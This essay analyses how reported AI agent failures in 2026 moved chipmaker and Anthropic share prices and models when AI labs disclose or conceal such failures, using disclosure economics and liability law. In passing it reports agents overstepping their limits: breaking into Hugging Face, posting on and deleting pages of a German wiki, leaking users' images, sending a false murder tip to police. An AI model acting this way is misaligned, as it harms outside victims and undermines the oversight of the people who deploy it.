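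The American market as a whole barely moved. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.48% and the Nasdaq 0.56%. Nvidia's abnormal return was −2.8% after subtracting the S&P 500's return, or −2.3% if Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market. Neither figure is far outside the ordinary daily range for a volatile share, but the simultaneous fall of so many chipmakers on three continents is harder to dismiss as ordinary volatility.

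### Fear of incidents or fear of a slowdown

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose that morning. Their gains probably lasted, because the S&P 500 sector that contains Alphabet and Meta ended the day 2.79% higher. The heaviest losses were among companies that sell equipment for building more AI. Investors who feared more agent failures should instead have sold shares in the companies that own and sell AI models, since those companies would face the lawsuits and lose the customers.

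That pattern fits a slowdown much better. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the big technology companies could stop spending on new data centres and keep earning money from those they already had. Nvidia would lose out, because its revenue comes from that spending. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, which would be a competitive effect.

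SoftBank is the main problem for this explanation, because it owns part of a lab and its shares fell furthest. If its OpenAI stake made up half its value and nothing else had changed, a 10% fall would mean that investors had cut OpenAI's value by 20%. By the same formula, that cut would have lowered Microsoft's value by about 2%, yet Microsoft's shares rose. Investors may have thought a slowdown would help the rest of Microsoft more than it hurt the OpenAI stake. SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, so some of its fall may have come from its exposure to chipmaking. Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI would postpone its IPO until 2027, which delays SoftBank's chance to sell its OpenAI shares easily.

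The timing also suggests that the incidents did not move the shares. The Hugging Face breach had been public for nearly eight weeks and the wiki for ten days. The news that weekend was that the heads of three competing labs had endorsed slower development. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) also cited the possibility of new regulation, which had lowered rivals' shares in the Tylenol case too. Cusson Leung of KGI Asia, quoted in Lim's *AI safety warnings rattle tech stocks* (2026), said that forecasts of demand for AI hardware had given too little weight to security, public acceptance and regulation.

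The disclosures may still have contributed indirectly to the chipmakers' loss. Roytburg writes that Amodei called for the slowdown after alarming demonstrations of what models could do in cyberattacks, and the summer's agent failures had included several real cyberattacks. If those failures made the call more likely, or made investors take it more seriously, they caused some of the loss. But the call also came after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said publicly that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. It isn't possible to tell from share prices how much of the loss each of these events caused.

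Many investors also doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria noted that the labs had not announced a halt to training, and the investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery". The fall therefore probably understates what a real slowdown would cost chipmakers. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by ten percentage points, Nvidia's abnormal loss of 2.8% would imply a 28% loss if one happened.

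Other bad news arrived at the same time. Oil rose above $108 a barrel that morning, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates two days later. Higher rates could have produced some of the same pattern as fear of a slowdown, because companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. But higher rates don't easily explain why shares in Alphabet and Microsoft, which also build data centres, rose.

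The episode looked minor by the end of the week. ABC News reported on 18 September that Nvidia shares were still up 18% for the year and AMD shares 155%.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares might have shown whether investors held the summer's failures against the company, but they began trading too late and moved too much.

The press had connected the failures with the flotation well before it happened. On 10 September, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported Coxon's resignation and the cyber incidents alongside the company's plans to list. Faisal writes that Anthropic was eventually priced at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that people had first expected. The higher figure was only an expectation, and nobody had bought Anthropic at that price. The $500 billion gap could include a large reputational penalty, but it had many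 other possible causes, including slower revenue growth, higher interest rates, a fall in technology shares and Amodei's own call to slow down.

The offer price was $83 a share. From there the shares moved as follows:

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Nasdaq fell 2.3% |
| 20 November | about $86 during the day | technology shares under pressure |
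| 23 November | fell 1.4% | Nvidia rose 31% |
| 24 November | closed at $81.91, after a low of $75.61 | wider market fell |
| 30 November | rose 15.9% to $106.45 | index funds due to buy |
| 3 December | closed at a record $121.04 | |
| 4 December | roughly flat, 45% above the offer | Nvidia fell 8% |

The first day's prices are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the second day's are from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026) reports that Anthropic's market value dipped below $1 trillion on 24 November, but other reports that day put it at about $1.5 trillion. The higher figure probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet hold.

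American shares had their best day since April 2025 on 23 November, after Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive. 凤凰网's *Anthropic大跌6.5% 上市后首次跌破IPO发行价* (2026) reports that all 30 companies in the main index of semiconductor shares rose by at least 3%, while Anthropic fell as investors bought other AI shares instead. Anthropic's loss was abnormally large after adjusting for the market, though there was no apparent bad news about its safety that day. If it had disclosed an agent failure that morning, many people would have blamed the disclosure.

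Explanations for the next day's fall were just as tentative. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) called the cause "not immediately clear". Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, quotes an investor who thought the IPO was overpriced and an analyst who worried about data centre construction slowing. Anthropic was then worth roughly 40 times its sales over the past year. Most of that value depends on profits far in the future, so a small change in expected growth can move the price more than the cost of any incident disclosed so far.

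The recovery had causes unrelated to the disclosures. Funds that follow MSCI's share indexes were due to add Anthropic at the close on 30 November, and one firm estimated that they could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) notes that Anthropic had fallen during a recent wider decline in technology shares. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), attributes part of the swings to the small number of shares available to trade. When few shares are available, one large buyer or seller can move the price a long way. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, probably less than a tenth of the total, and investors had traded about 2.3 billion by 3 December.

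None of these accounts links a price movement to an agent failure, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have disclosed a major new one between 19 November and 4 December. Investors already knew about the summer's failures when they bought at $83, so any penalty was probably in the price from the start. The recovery is therefore not evidence that investors forgave those failures.

### The study that is now possible

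Once Anthropic discloses another failure, researchers will be able to measure its abnormal return directly. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would add a second lab. The first estimates will be very imprecise. Based on reported prices, Anthropic's daily returns had a standard deviation of roughly 7% in its first two weeks of trading. With that much volatility, a one-day abnormal loss would have to exceed about 14%, or $300 billion at the 4 December price, to be statistically significant.

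Researchers can't fit a market model to 120 days of Anthropic's trading until about mid-May 2027, and they should leave out the first few weeks. Until then, they would have to assume that Anthropic's shares move in line with the market, which would have been badly wrong on 23 November.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 December that CoreWeave had fallen 12% and Nvidia 8% while Anthropic was flat. Anthropic therefore had an excellent day compared with companies that supply AI infrastructure, even though its own price hardly moved. Investors might have expected it to take customers from OpenAI. A study should therefore report results against both the whole market and a basket of AI shares that excludes the other labs' owners and suppliers.

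*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) offers a way to build such a basket. It measures how closely each company's shares move with growth in AI use, based on records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. Over the five days around a major lab's model release, shares with high exposure beat those with low exposure by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for standard market factors. This gap could serve as an extra control for general AI news. It also shows why researchers should set aside failures that a lab discloses in the documents published with a new model, since good news about the model could hide any loss.

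Researchers would also need to record who revealed each failure and the minute it became public. The Philadelphia police announced the false tip before Anthropic published its report, so a study that used only the report's timestamp would miss the first reaction. An independent grader should rate each failure's severity without seeing the share price, because someone who knew the price could easily decide afterwards that the failures followed by large losses had been the serious ones.

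To have an 80% chance of detecting an average one-day loss of 1%, even a careful study would need about 31 disclosures if daily noise were 2%, 71 if it were 3%, and nearly 400 if it were 7%, as in the first two weeks. Anthropic made about four major disclosures between July and October 2026. At that rate, collecting 71 would take about six years. Testing whether shares fall one percentage point less when a company volunteers a failure than when someone else exposes it would require four times as many disclosures.

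Measuring price changes within the day could give an answer sooner. If the daily noise is 3%, the noise over half an hour is about 0.8%, and six disclosures would be enough. But share prices are often more volatile than usual around important news, and this method would work only if investors understood a failure within half an hour. The public took weeks to learn the full extent of the Hugging Face breach, and most of the loss after serious meat recalls came after the first day.

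Customers' behaviour may be easier to measure. The OpenRouter records show how much each anonymous user spends on each model every day, and 70% of users buy from at least two providers, so they can switch quickly. Borri and colleagues' data end in April 2026, before the disclosures began. With later data, researchers could test whether users moved away from OpenAI's models more than from other labs' models after 21 July, without needing a share price. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and probably has an unusually large share of software developers, so large companies with long contracts might react differently.

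## What the evidence predicts about a lab's decision to report

A lab that discovers an agent failure has to decide whether to report it long before researchers can measure what such reports cost. Evidence from other industries can at least show what the decision depends on. For a lab that cares only about its own value, three quantities matter: the loss if it discloses the failure (D), the loss if someone else exposes it (C), and the chance of exposure (p). Silence costs p × C on average, so the lab keeps quiet if

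p × C < D, which means p < D ÷ C

The disclosure threshold is D ÷ C. In Amir and colleagues' study of cyberattacks, companies lost 0.72% of their value over 30 trading days after disclosing an attack, and 3.56% after outsiders exposed one they had withheld, which gives a threshold of about 20%. A company facing those losses would keep quiet if it thought the chance of exposure was below one in five.

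### Adjusting the threshold

The 20% threshold is only a rough guide. It rises to about 30% if C excludes the extra damage done by the withheld attacks, about 1.2 percentage points. The 0.72% loss is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if disclosure costs nothing, a company has no financial reason to hide anything.

D and C should both exclude losses that the company can't avoid. Suppose a failure costs a company $3 billion even if nobody finds out, $6.5 billion if the company discloses it and $9 billion if a journalist exposes it. D is then $3.5 billion and C is $6 billion, so the threshold is 58%. Using the full losses would give 72% and make silence look more attractive than it is.

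Lawsuits, which CLS Blue Sky Blog gives as the likely reason for most silence, affect both sides of the ratio. If a lawsuit costs 1% of the company's value in either case, the cyberattack threshold rises from 20% to 38%, which favours silence. The risk of being sued would favour disclosure only if concealment made the lawsuit more than about five times as expensive.

The executives who decide may also have a higher threshold than their shareholders. An executive who sees a 50% chance of leaving and selling their shares before any exposure will count only half of C, which doubles the threshold to 40%.

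### Failures inside and outside the lab

The chance of exposure depends heavily on where the failure happened. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion would lose the same percentages of its value as the companies in the cyberattack study, which is $720 million if it discloses the failure and $3.56 billion if it is exposed. If the only evidence is in the lab's own records, the chance of exposure might be 5%. Silence would then cost $178 million on average, less than disclosure, so the lab would keep quiet. If the agent broke into another company, that company has records too, and the chance might be 50%. Silence would then cost $1.78 billion on average, so the lab would disclose.

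In practice, these two failures would not cause the same losses, since an outside victim can sue. But with a 5% chance of exposure, C would have to be more than 20 times D for a lab to have a financial reason to report an internal failure.

An internal failure can still leak. If each employee who knows about it has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance of a leak passes the 20% threshold once 23 employees know. A lab can reduce this risk by giving staff another way to raise concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites reports about AI safety, a category it defines as breaches of law or intentional breaches of company policy. An agent failure that nobody intended may be neither, although the policy also invites reports of misconduct it doesn't list.

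The chance of exposure also grows with time, because records last. OpenAI may have thought that nobody would notice its agents' messages on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers who found the messages rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Even if the chance of discovery is only 2% each month, the cumulative chance passes the 20% threshold within a year.

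A lab hiding several failures takes a larger risk than it would seem from looking at each one separately. If it hides ten failures and each has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one comes out is 40%. If that one prompts an investigation that uncovers the rest, the lab would do better to publish all ten together. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in batches.

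### Why silence might give a lab away

Investors might also mark down a company simply for saying nothing, even if no one exposes the failure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion, which economists call unraveling.

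The same reasoning would apply to four labs with hidden failures that will cost them nothing, $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion. If all four are silent, investors mark each down by the average, $3 billion. The lab with no losses proves its clean record and recovers the $3 billion. The average for the other three is now $4 billion, so the lab with a $2 billion loss gains by disclosing it. That leaves two labs with an average loss of $5 billion, so the one with a $4 billion loss discloses it too. Investors then know that the last lab has the $6 billion loss, even though it has said nothing.

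If this happened in practice, a law against lying would make mandatory reporting unnecessary. The companies that withheld cyberattacks show that it often doesn't happen. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the argument, and agent failures violate several of them.

### Investors don't know whether there is anything to disclose

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but investors can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding a failure, has had none or hasn't looked for one. In a 1985 model, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that this uncertainty lets managers withhold their worst news. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) similarly argue that companies that know their product is dangerous can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that never tested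 theirs.

A simple version shows how much a lab could hide. Suppose that a failure is equally likely to cost a lab anything from 0% to 10% of its value, and that nobody else can expose it. Investors mark down a silent lab by the average loss they think it might be hiding, allowing for the chance that it is hiding nothing. A lab discloses a failure only if the loss is smaller than this markdown. The largest loss it will disclose is

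10% × (1 − √(1 − q²)) ÷ q

where q is the chance, in investors' eyes, that the lab has had a failure.

| Chance that the lab has had a failure (q) | Largest loss it discloses | Share of failures it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 95% | 7.2% | 28% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

In this model, a lab gains most from silence when investors don't suspect a failure. Even when investors are 95% sure that there has been one, the lab still hides the worst quarter or so of failures. The events of summer 2026 must have made investors more suspicious of every lab, so the model predicts that labs will report more failures afterwards but still hide the most serious ones.

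CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that managers disclose a cyberattack when investors already see a 40% chance that one has happened. Amir and colleagues inferred this figure from share prices rather than by asking investors. They assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a company would disclose. Under that assumption, the largest loss is twice the average, or 1.44%, which is 40% of the 3.56% loss after exposure. The earlier 20% figure comes from almost the same calculation, but with the average disclosed loss instead of the largest.

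### Proof is expensive

A lab can't easily prove that it has had no failures. For example, Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts by September and soon afterwards found failures of a different kind. Publishing a failure can also help attackers or reveal how a lab trains its models.

Dranove and Jin credit Jovanovic, among others, with showing in 1982 that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model applies similar reasoning to managers who report to investors. If investors knew that every lab had had a failure costing between 0% and 10% of its value, and disclosure itself cost another 1%, labs would disclose losses of up to 8% and hide larger ones. For a lab worth $1 trillion, 1% is $10 billion, far more than it costs to investigate a failure and write a report. Disclosure costs could explain why labs left many failures unreported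 only if a report gave away something very valuable.

Grossman suggests a way around the problem of proof. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious if the warranty is weak. A lab could similarly promise to compensate anyone its agents harm, which would be expensive only if the lab was hiding serious problems. The promise would be worth little to victims who don't know whose agent harmed them, as Hugging Face didn't at first.

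### People trust silence too much

Unraveling also requires people to assume the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which one player had information and could share it with another player or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The players who withheld information had, on average, correctly judged how receivers would react.

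Professional investors may be more sceptical than players in an experiment, but they don't seem to have detected which companies were hiding cyberattacks. Amir and colleagues found that these companies' shares beat the market by 1% between the tenth and the second trading day before outsiders exposed the attack. Investors get little feedback because most hidden attacks never become public. The exposure of the German wiki gave them a rare chance to learn what a lab's silence had meant.

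A good record can also discourage a lab from reporting. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who fear that disclosing good results now will oblige them to disclose worse ones later. A lab that publishes its number of failures after a quarter with few of them will find it hard to stop when the number rises.

### A duty to report can discourage searching

A law could require labs to report every failure they know about, but a lab can avoid that duty by not looking for failures. Polinsky and Shavell compare voluntary and mandatory disclosure when testing a product for danger costs money. In an invented example with the same structure, a company earns $64 million if tests prove its product safe, $16 million if they prove it dangerous and, under mandatory disclosure, $36 million if it never tests. Both test results are equally likely.

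If a company has to publish the result, it earns an average of $40 million by testing, only $4 million more than by not testing. Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies test. Buyers are warier of silent companies because some are hiding bad results, so a silent company earns about $28 million. A company that tests has an even chance of a good result, which earns it $64 million, or a bad one, which it can withhold and still earn $28 million. Its average is $46 million, about $18 million more than if it hadn't tested. A company would therefore run a test costing $10 million only if it could withhold a bad result.

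Either system can therefore be better for society. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers learn everything the companies know, but the companies know less. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the trade-off would disappear if the government could also regulate how much companies test, but existing rules only partly do this. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

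The trade-off also disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Buyers then don't need to know about the danger, because they expect full compensation, and the company sets its price to cover the risk. But if companies pay only when they were careless, the trade-off remains.

Polinsky and Shavell's model fits agent failures imperfectly because it assumes that the people at risk are the company's customers. Hugging Face was harmed by a test rather than by a product it had bought, and OpenAI's customers might keep buying even if they knew every detail. The model also leaves out some of a lab's reasons to search for failures, since finding one may help it prevent a worse one. Anthropic searched its own tests in July without any clear duty to publish what it found. It is impossible to say whether it would have searched as widely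 under such a duty.

Reporting rules can also distort which tests labs choose to run. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that publishing hospitals' results may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. If governments or customers judged labs by how many failures they reported, labs might similarly avoid the most demanding tests, which are the most likely to reveal a dangerous model.

### What rivals do

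Disclosure is more expensive for a lab that acts alone, because some of its customers may leave for a rival that has said nothing. Suppose two labs have each had a similar failure, and disclosing it costs a lab $3 billion if it acts alone or $1 billion if the other lab also discloses, while exposure costs $6 billion.

| Chance of exposure | What each lab does | Would both gain from a rule that makes them disclose? |
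|---|---|---|
| below 17% | keeps quiet whatever its rival does | no |
| 17% to 50% | copies its rival | yes, if both are silent |
| above 50% | discloses whatever its rival does | no, they already disclose |

In the middle range, both labs might keep quiet even though both would lose less if they disclosed together. One lab's disclosure is enough to change the other's decision. Anthropic's first report followed OpenAI's admission, as the example would predict, but Anthropic may have searched its tests simply because it had learned what to look for.

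Contagion gives both labs a reason to stay silent. If each disclosure also cost the other lab $1 billion, perhaps because investors expected new rules, a duty to disclose would cost each lab $2 billion. Both would then oppose the duty unless the chance of exposure was above 33%. If one lab's exposure also cost the other $3 billion, both would favour the duty once the chance of exposure passed 22%. Labs that expect a rival's scandal to damage them therefore have a reason to support compulsory reporting, even if they would rather not report their own failures.

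The cigarette industry is an extreme case of competitors staying silent together. Dranove and Jin explain that even the makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to discuss smoking's long-term dangers, because doing so would reduce demand for all cigarettes. They also describe a model in which two competitors stay silent even though disclosure is free, because it would let customers compare quality and push prices down. AI labs have been less united, since Anthropic publicly contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's.

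A reporting rule can make disclosure less damaging to a company by limiting who sees the report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and treats who receives a report and whether the person making it is anonymous as basic design choices. The European Union's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. These reports go to officials and not the public, so a lab should lose fewer customers by filing them, but investors will learn nothing from them unless someone leaks them.

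### Predictions and the labs' conduct in 2026

A lab that cared only about its value would treat different failures differently:

| Failure | Chance of exposure | Loss from disclosing | Prediction | Conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm that the victim has noticed | high | high | quick admission | OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach five days after the victim announced it |
| Harm that the victim has missed | moderate | high, but lower after a rival's admission | silence unless a rival goes first | Anthropic reported three incidents nine days after OpenAI's admission |
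| Strange behaviour on a neglected website | low at first | moderate | silence | OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki |
| Mild misbehaviour inside the lab | low | close to zero | could go either way | OpenAI published six reports after the wiki story broke |
| Serious misbehaviour inside the lab | low | high | silence | mostly unknown |

The predictions fit fairly well, but it is easy to choose a plausible chance of exposure after learning what the lab did. In a proper test, someone would estimate that chance before knowing the lab's decision, using facts such as how many outsiders held records of the failure. The last row is the most important and the hardest to check, because there is no evidence of an incident that a lab has successfully kept quiet.

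OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also fits the pattern. It sets rules for reporting flaws that OpenAI's staff and AI agents find in other companies' software. OpenAI published it in September 2025, almost a year before it had a framework for reporting its own agents' failures. Reporting another company's flaw does a lab little harm and makes it look responsible, so it is unsurprising that this policy came first. But the policy was also easier to write, because software companies already had well-established customs for reporting such flaws.

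Two disclosures fit the predictions poorly. In July, OpenAI volunteered that it had taken a misaligned internal model offline, although few outsiders could have discovered this. In October, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false tip from Claude that they had apparently not traced to an AI. Anthropic had some reason to disclose it, since exposure would have been more embarrassing than the tip itself and the company was about to sell shares to investors who might sue over anything it had hidden. But the police seem unlikely to have identified Claude on their own.

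### Motives beyond the share price

A lab may also value disclosure for its own sake. If B is what that is worth to it, the lab keeps quiet only if

p × C < D − B

For the lab worth $100 billion, a B of $500 million would lower the threshold from 20% to 6%. If B is larger than D, the lab discloses even if nobody could otherwise find out about the incident.

Staff are one likely source of B. Many researchers joined the labs because they worry about dangerous AI, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed that they can leave publicly. If hiding a failure drove away 50 researchers and each cost $10 million to replace, that alone would account for the $500 million.

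A reputation for safety has a less certain effect. If a safety lapse would harm Anthropic disproportionately, as the company warns in its S-1, D and C are both higher. If both double, the threshold stays at 20%. The reputation encourages openness only if it increases customers' penalty for concealment by a larger proportion than their penalty for the failure itself. For example, if D rose by half and C tripled, the threshold would fall to 10%.

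A lab may also disclose because it believes in its mission of making AI safe. Its report may help other labs find similar failures, as OpenAI's helped Anthropic. A lab that cared only about its valuation would not count this as a benefit, and might regret helping a competitor. A lab that wants stricter rules for the whole industry may also disclose its own failures as evidence for them. The White House did respond to Anthropic's October disclosures with demands on every AI company, but the same evidence could lead to rules the lab dislikes.

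Finally, if labs reported incidents to advertise their models' power, they would publish impressive failures and leave out clumsy ones. In 2026 they published both. The attacks on real companies were impressive, but the invented earnings figures, the bogus murder tip and the 20 incomplete visa applications were not. A wish for publicity may have made some reports easier to publish, but it can't explain why labs disclosed the clumsy failures.

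It is hard to separate the other motives, because a sincere lab and one that wants to seem sincere may publish the same report. OpenAI's shift from candour in July to silence about the wiki in August is more informative, because its stated mission and many of its employees stayed the same over those few weeks. The value OpenAI placed on openness apparently did not outweigh the added drawbacks of another admission so soon after the Hugging Face breach.

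## Whether market losses can replace regulation

After false accounts brought down the energy company Enron, many American politicians called for tighter rules. The finance professor Jonathan Karpoff thought the market would do a better job. Karpoff and John Lott had studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. According to a University of Washington summary, the average company lost $60.8 million in market value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that, or about $3.3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

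These figures are the best argument for market discipline, meaning pressure toward safety from investors, customers, lenders and insurers rather than the state. The loss was about 18 times the legal costs. Investors imposed it when the press first reported the allegations, long before most courts would have reached a verdict, and no official had to work out the right fine. Karpoff argued that even Enron's honest business failed because buyers and sellers of electricity stopped trusting the company to honor its deals. He also warned that large, arbitrary increases in criminal penalties could crowd out reputation and raise costs for consumers.

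Market losses can replace regulation of an AI lab only if investors and customers learn about its failures and the victims are people whose business the lab wants to keep. The lab must also be able to pay for the worst harm it could cause, and its managers must bear some of the loss. Amir and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of data breaches become public, so investors often don't learn about failures. Even if every failure became public, market losses would not be enough when the victims don't do business with the lab.

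### Customers and strangers

Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, use the example of an electroplating company to explain why reputation might do little to prevent pollution. If the company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, it harms people who fish downstream. They can't take their business elsewhere, because they never bought anything from the company. Its customers could, but they have little reason to, because their plating is as good as before. The paper tests this idea on 283 environmental violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 1991.

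Share prices fell by an average of 1.58% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.92% when it first reported charges or a lawsuit. Legal penalties, including cleanup costs, were large enough to explain the losses. In the 35 cases with a known penalty, the penalty averaged 1.70% of the company's market value, and the share price fell by an average of 1.55%.

| Offence | Main victims | Average loss in market value | Part due to legal penalties |
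|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, 1978–1987 | mostly people who dealt with the company | $60.8 million | 5.5% |
| False accounts, 1978–2002 | investors | 38% | 8.8% |
| Pollution, 1980–1991 | mostly strangers | 1.55% | all of it |

With only 35 cases, the comparison is imprecise. Judging by the reported test statistic, the data can't rule out a reputational penalty of up to about 1.7% of market value, as large as the legal penalties. Later work makes a large penalty less likely. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) again found that losses were similar in size to legal penalties. A summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova puts the sample at 478 violations, with documented fines for 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and, in more recent data, found smaller falls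 in share prices and again no significant reputational penalty on average.

Karpoff therefore favoured the market as a deterrent to fraud but found that the law was the main deterrent to pollution. Both conclusions fit the economist Gary Becker's theory of punishment, in which the expected penalty for an offence, including lost reputation as well as legal penalties, should equal the harm it does to society. The law therefore has to impose nearly all of the penalty for offences that customers barely punish.

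Many of the agent failures in 2026 harmed people who were not the company's customers. The Philadelphia police did not complain as Anthropic customers, and the owner of the German wiki had not hired OpenAI's agents. But these failures can also make customers worry about their own safety. A plating company's toxic waste doesn't show whether its plating is good, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's system might also ignore its user's instructions. Some of OpenAI's failures harmed customers directly, as when agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

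A lab will therefore probably lose more reputation than a polluter. But the loss depends on what customers fear for themselves, which may have little to do with how much strangers suffer. If an agent gets good results for its user by deceiving other people, the user may have no complaint.

This could distort a lab's decisions. In an invented example, a lab is about to release an agent that has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers. Tests costing $20 million would reduce the chance to 5%, and tests costing $60 million would reduce it to 4%. If the damage happens, customers' worries will cost the lab $200 million in future profit.

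| Spending on tests | Chance of damage | Tests plus expected damage | Tests plus lab's expected loss of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10% | $100 million | $20 million |
| $20 million | 5% | $70 million | $30 million |
| $60 million | 4% | $100 million | $68 million |

Society does best if the lab spends $20 million, but a lab that worries only about customers spends nothing. Market discipline exists in this example, but the $200 million loss, though substantial, is too small to change the lab's decision.

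### Harm larger than the company

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they have no financial reason to care how far the damage from an incident exceeds the company's value. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that companies in this position take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 4 December 2026. If it had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss would be only $22 billion, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. They would reject a $50 billion precaution that removed the danger, even though it would prevent twice that much expected harm. Shareholders of a lab worth $20 billion would spend at most $200 million to remove the same danger.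 Market discipline is therefore weakest for small developers with powerful models, and for any developer close to bankruptcy.

### What managers notice

Even a loss that shareholders feel has to influence the people who make decisions about safety. Bromiley and Marcus tested this by asking whether a manager at Ford would have found it profitable to sell the Pinto with its dangerous fuel tank. They calculated the expected gain as

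G = I − P × C

where I is the extra income from selling the defective car, P is the chance of a recall and C is the cost of the recall.

Ford saved $16.5 million to $34.5 million in 1981 dollars by not changing the Pinto's fuel tank. It also earned an estimated $12.4 million to $20.1 million by bringing the car to market five to eight months sooner. Bromiley and Marcus estimate that lawsuits over deaths and injuries cost Ford $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Without a recall, Ford would still have come out $5.3 million to $21.0 million ahead, so the threat of being sued was not enough to deter it.

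The stock market did not reliably make up the difference either. Bromiley and Marcus applied the average two-day loss after a recall, 0.64%, to Ford's market value of $4.2 billion and got a loss of $27 million. Selling the defective car was therefore profitable unless the chance of a recall was more than 20% at the lower estimate of Ford's gain, or almost 80% at the higher one. The real chance was probably much lower. Between 1981 and 1987, only seven of the regulator's 29 requests for recalls led to any recall, and many defects presumably never led to a request.

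The calculation relies on an average for all carmakers, and investors may have reacted much more strongly to the Pinto. A jury today might also award far more to the victims. But managers would have struggled to learn even the average from experience. Only two of the 91 recalls in the sample came with a statistically significant fall in the share price over two days, while three came with a significant rise. One finance officer at Ford noticed that its shares fell on the day a court acquitted the company in a Pinto trial, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. The officer concluded that the share price was an unreliable guide to how the company was doing.

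Anthropic's managers would also have difficulty detecting a market penalty. The shares typically moved by about 7% a day in their first two weeks of trading, so nobody inside the company could have recognised a 1% fall caused by an agent failure. Fear of a penalty might still deter managers without good evidence of one. But that deterrent would depend on what they believe about investors, and a few disclosures with no visible effect on the share price could weaken it.

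### When lawsuits or rules work better

If market losses are not enough, the state can let victims sue after the harm or regulate the activity in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that decide which works better. Agent failures don't fall clearly on one side:

| Consideration | Situation with agent failures | Favours |
|---|---|---|
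| Who knows more about the risk | labs know far more than officials | lawsuits |
| Whether the company can pay in full | usually, but not after a catastrophe | rules, for the worst harms |
| Whether the company might escape a lawsuit | victims may not notice the harm or know whose agent caused it | rules |
| Cost of running the system | lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, while inspections cost money all the time | lawsuits |

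The advantage in the last row is smaller than it looks. Shavell's later article cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

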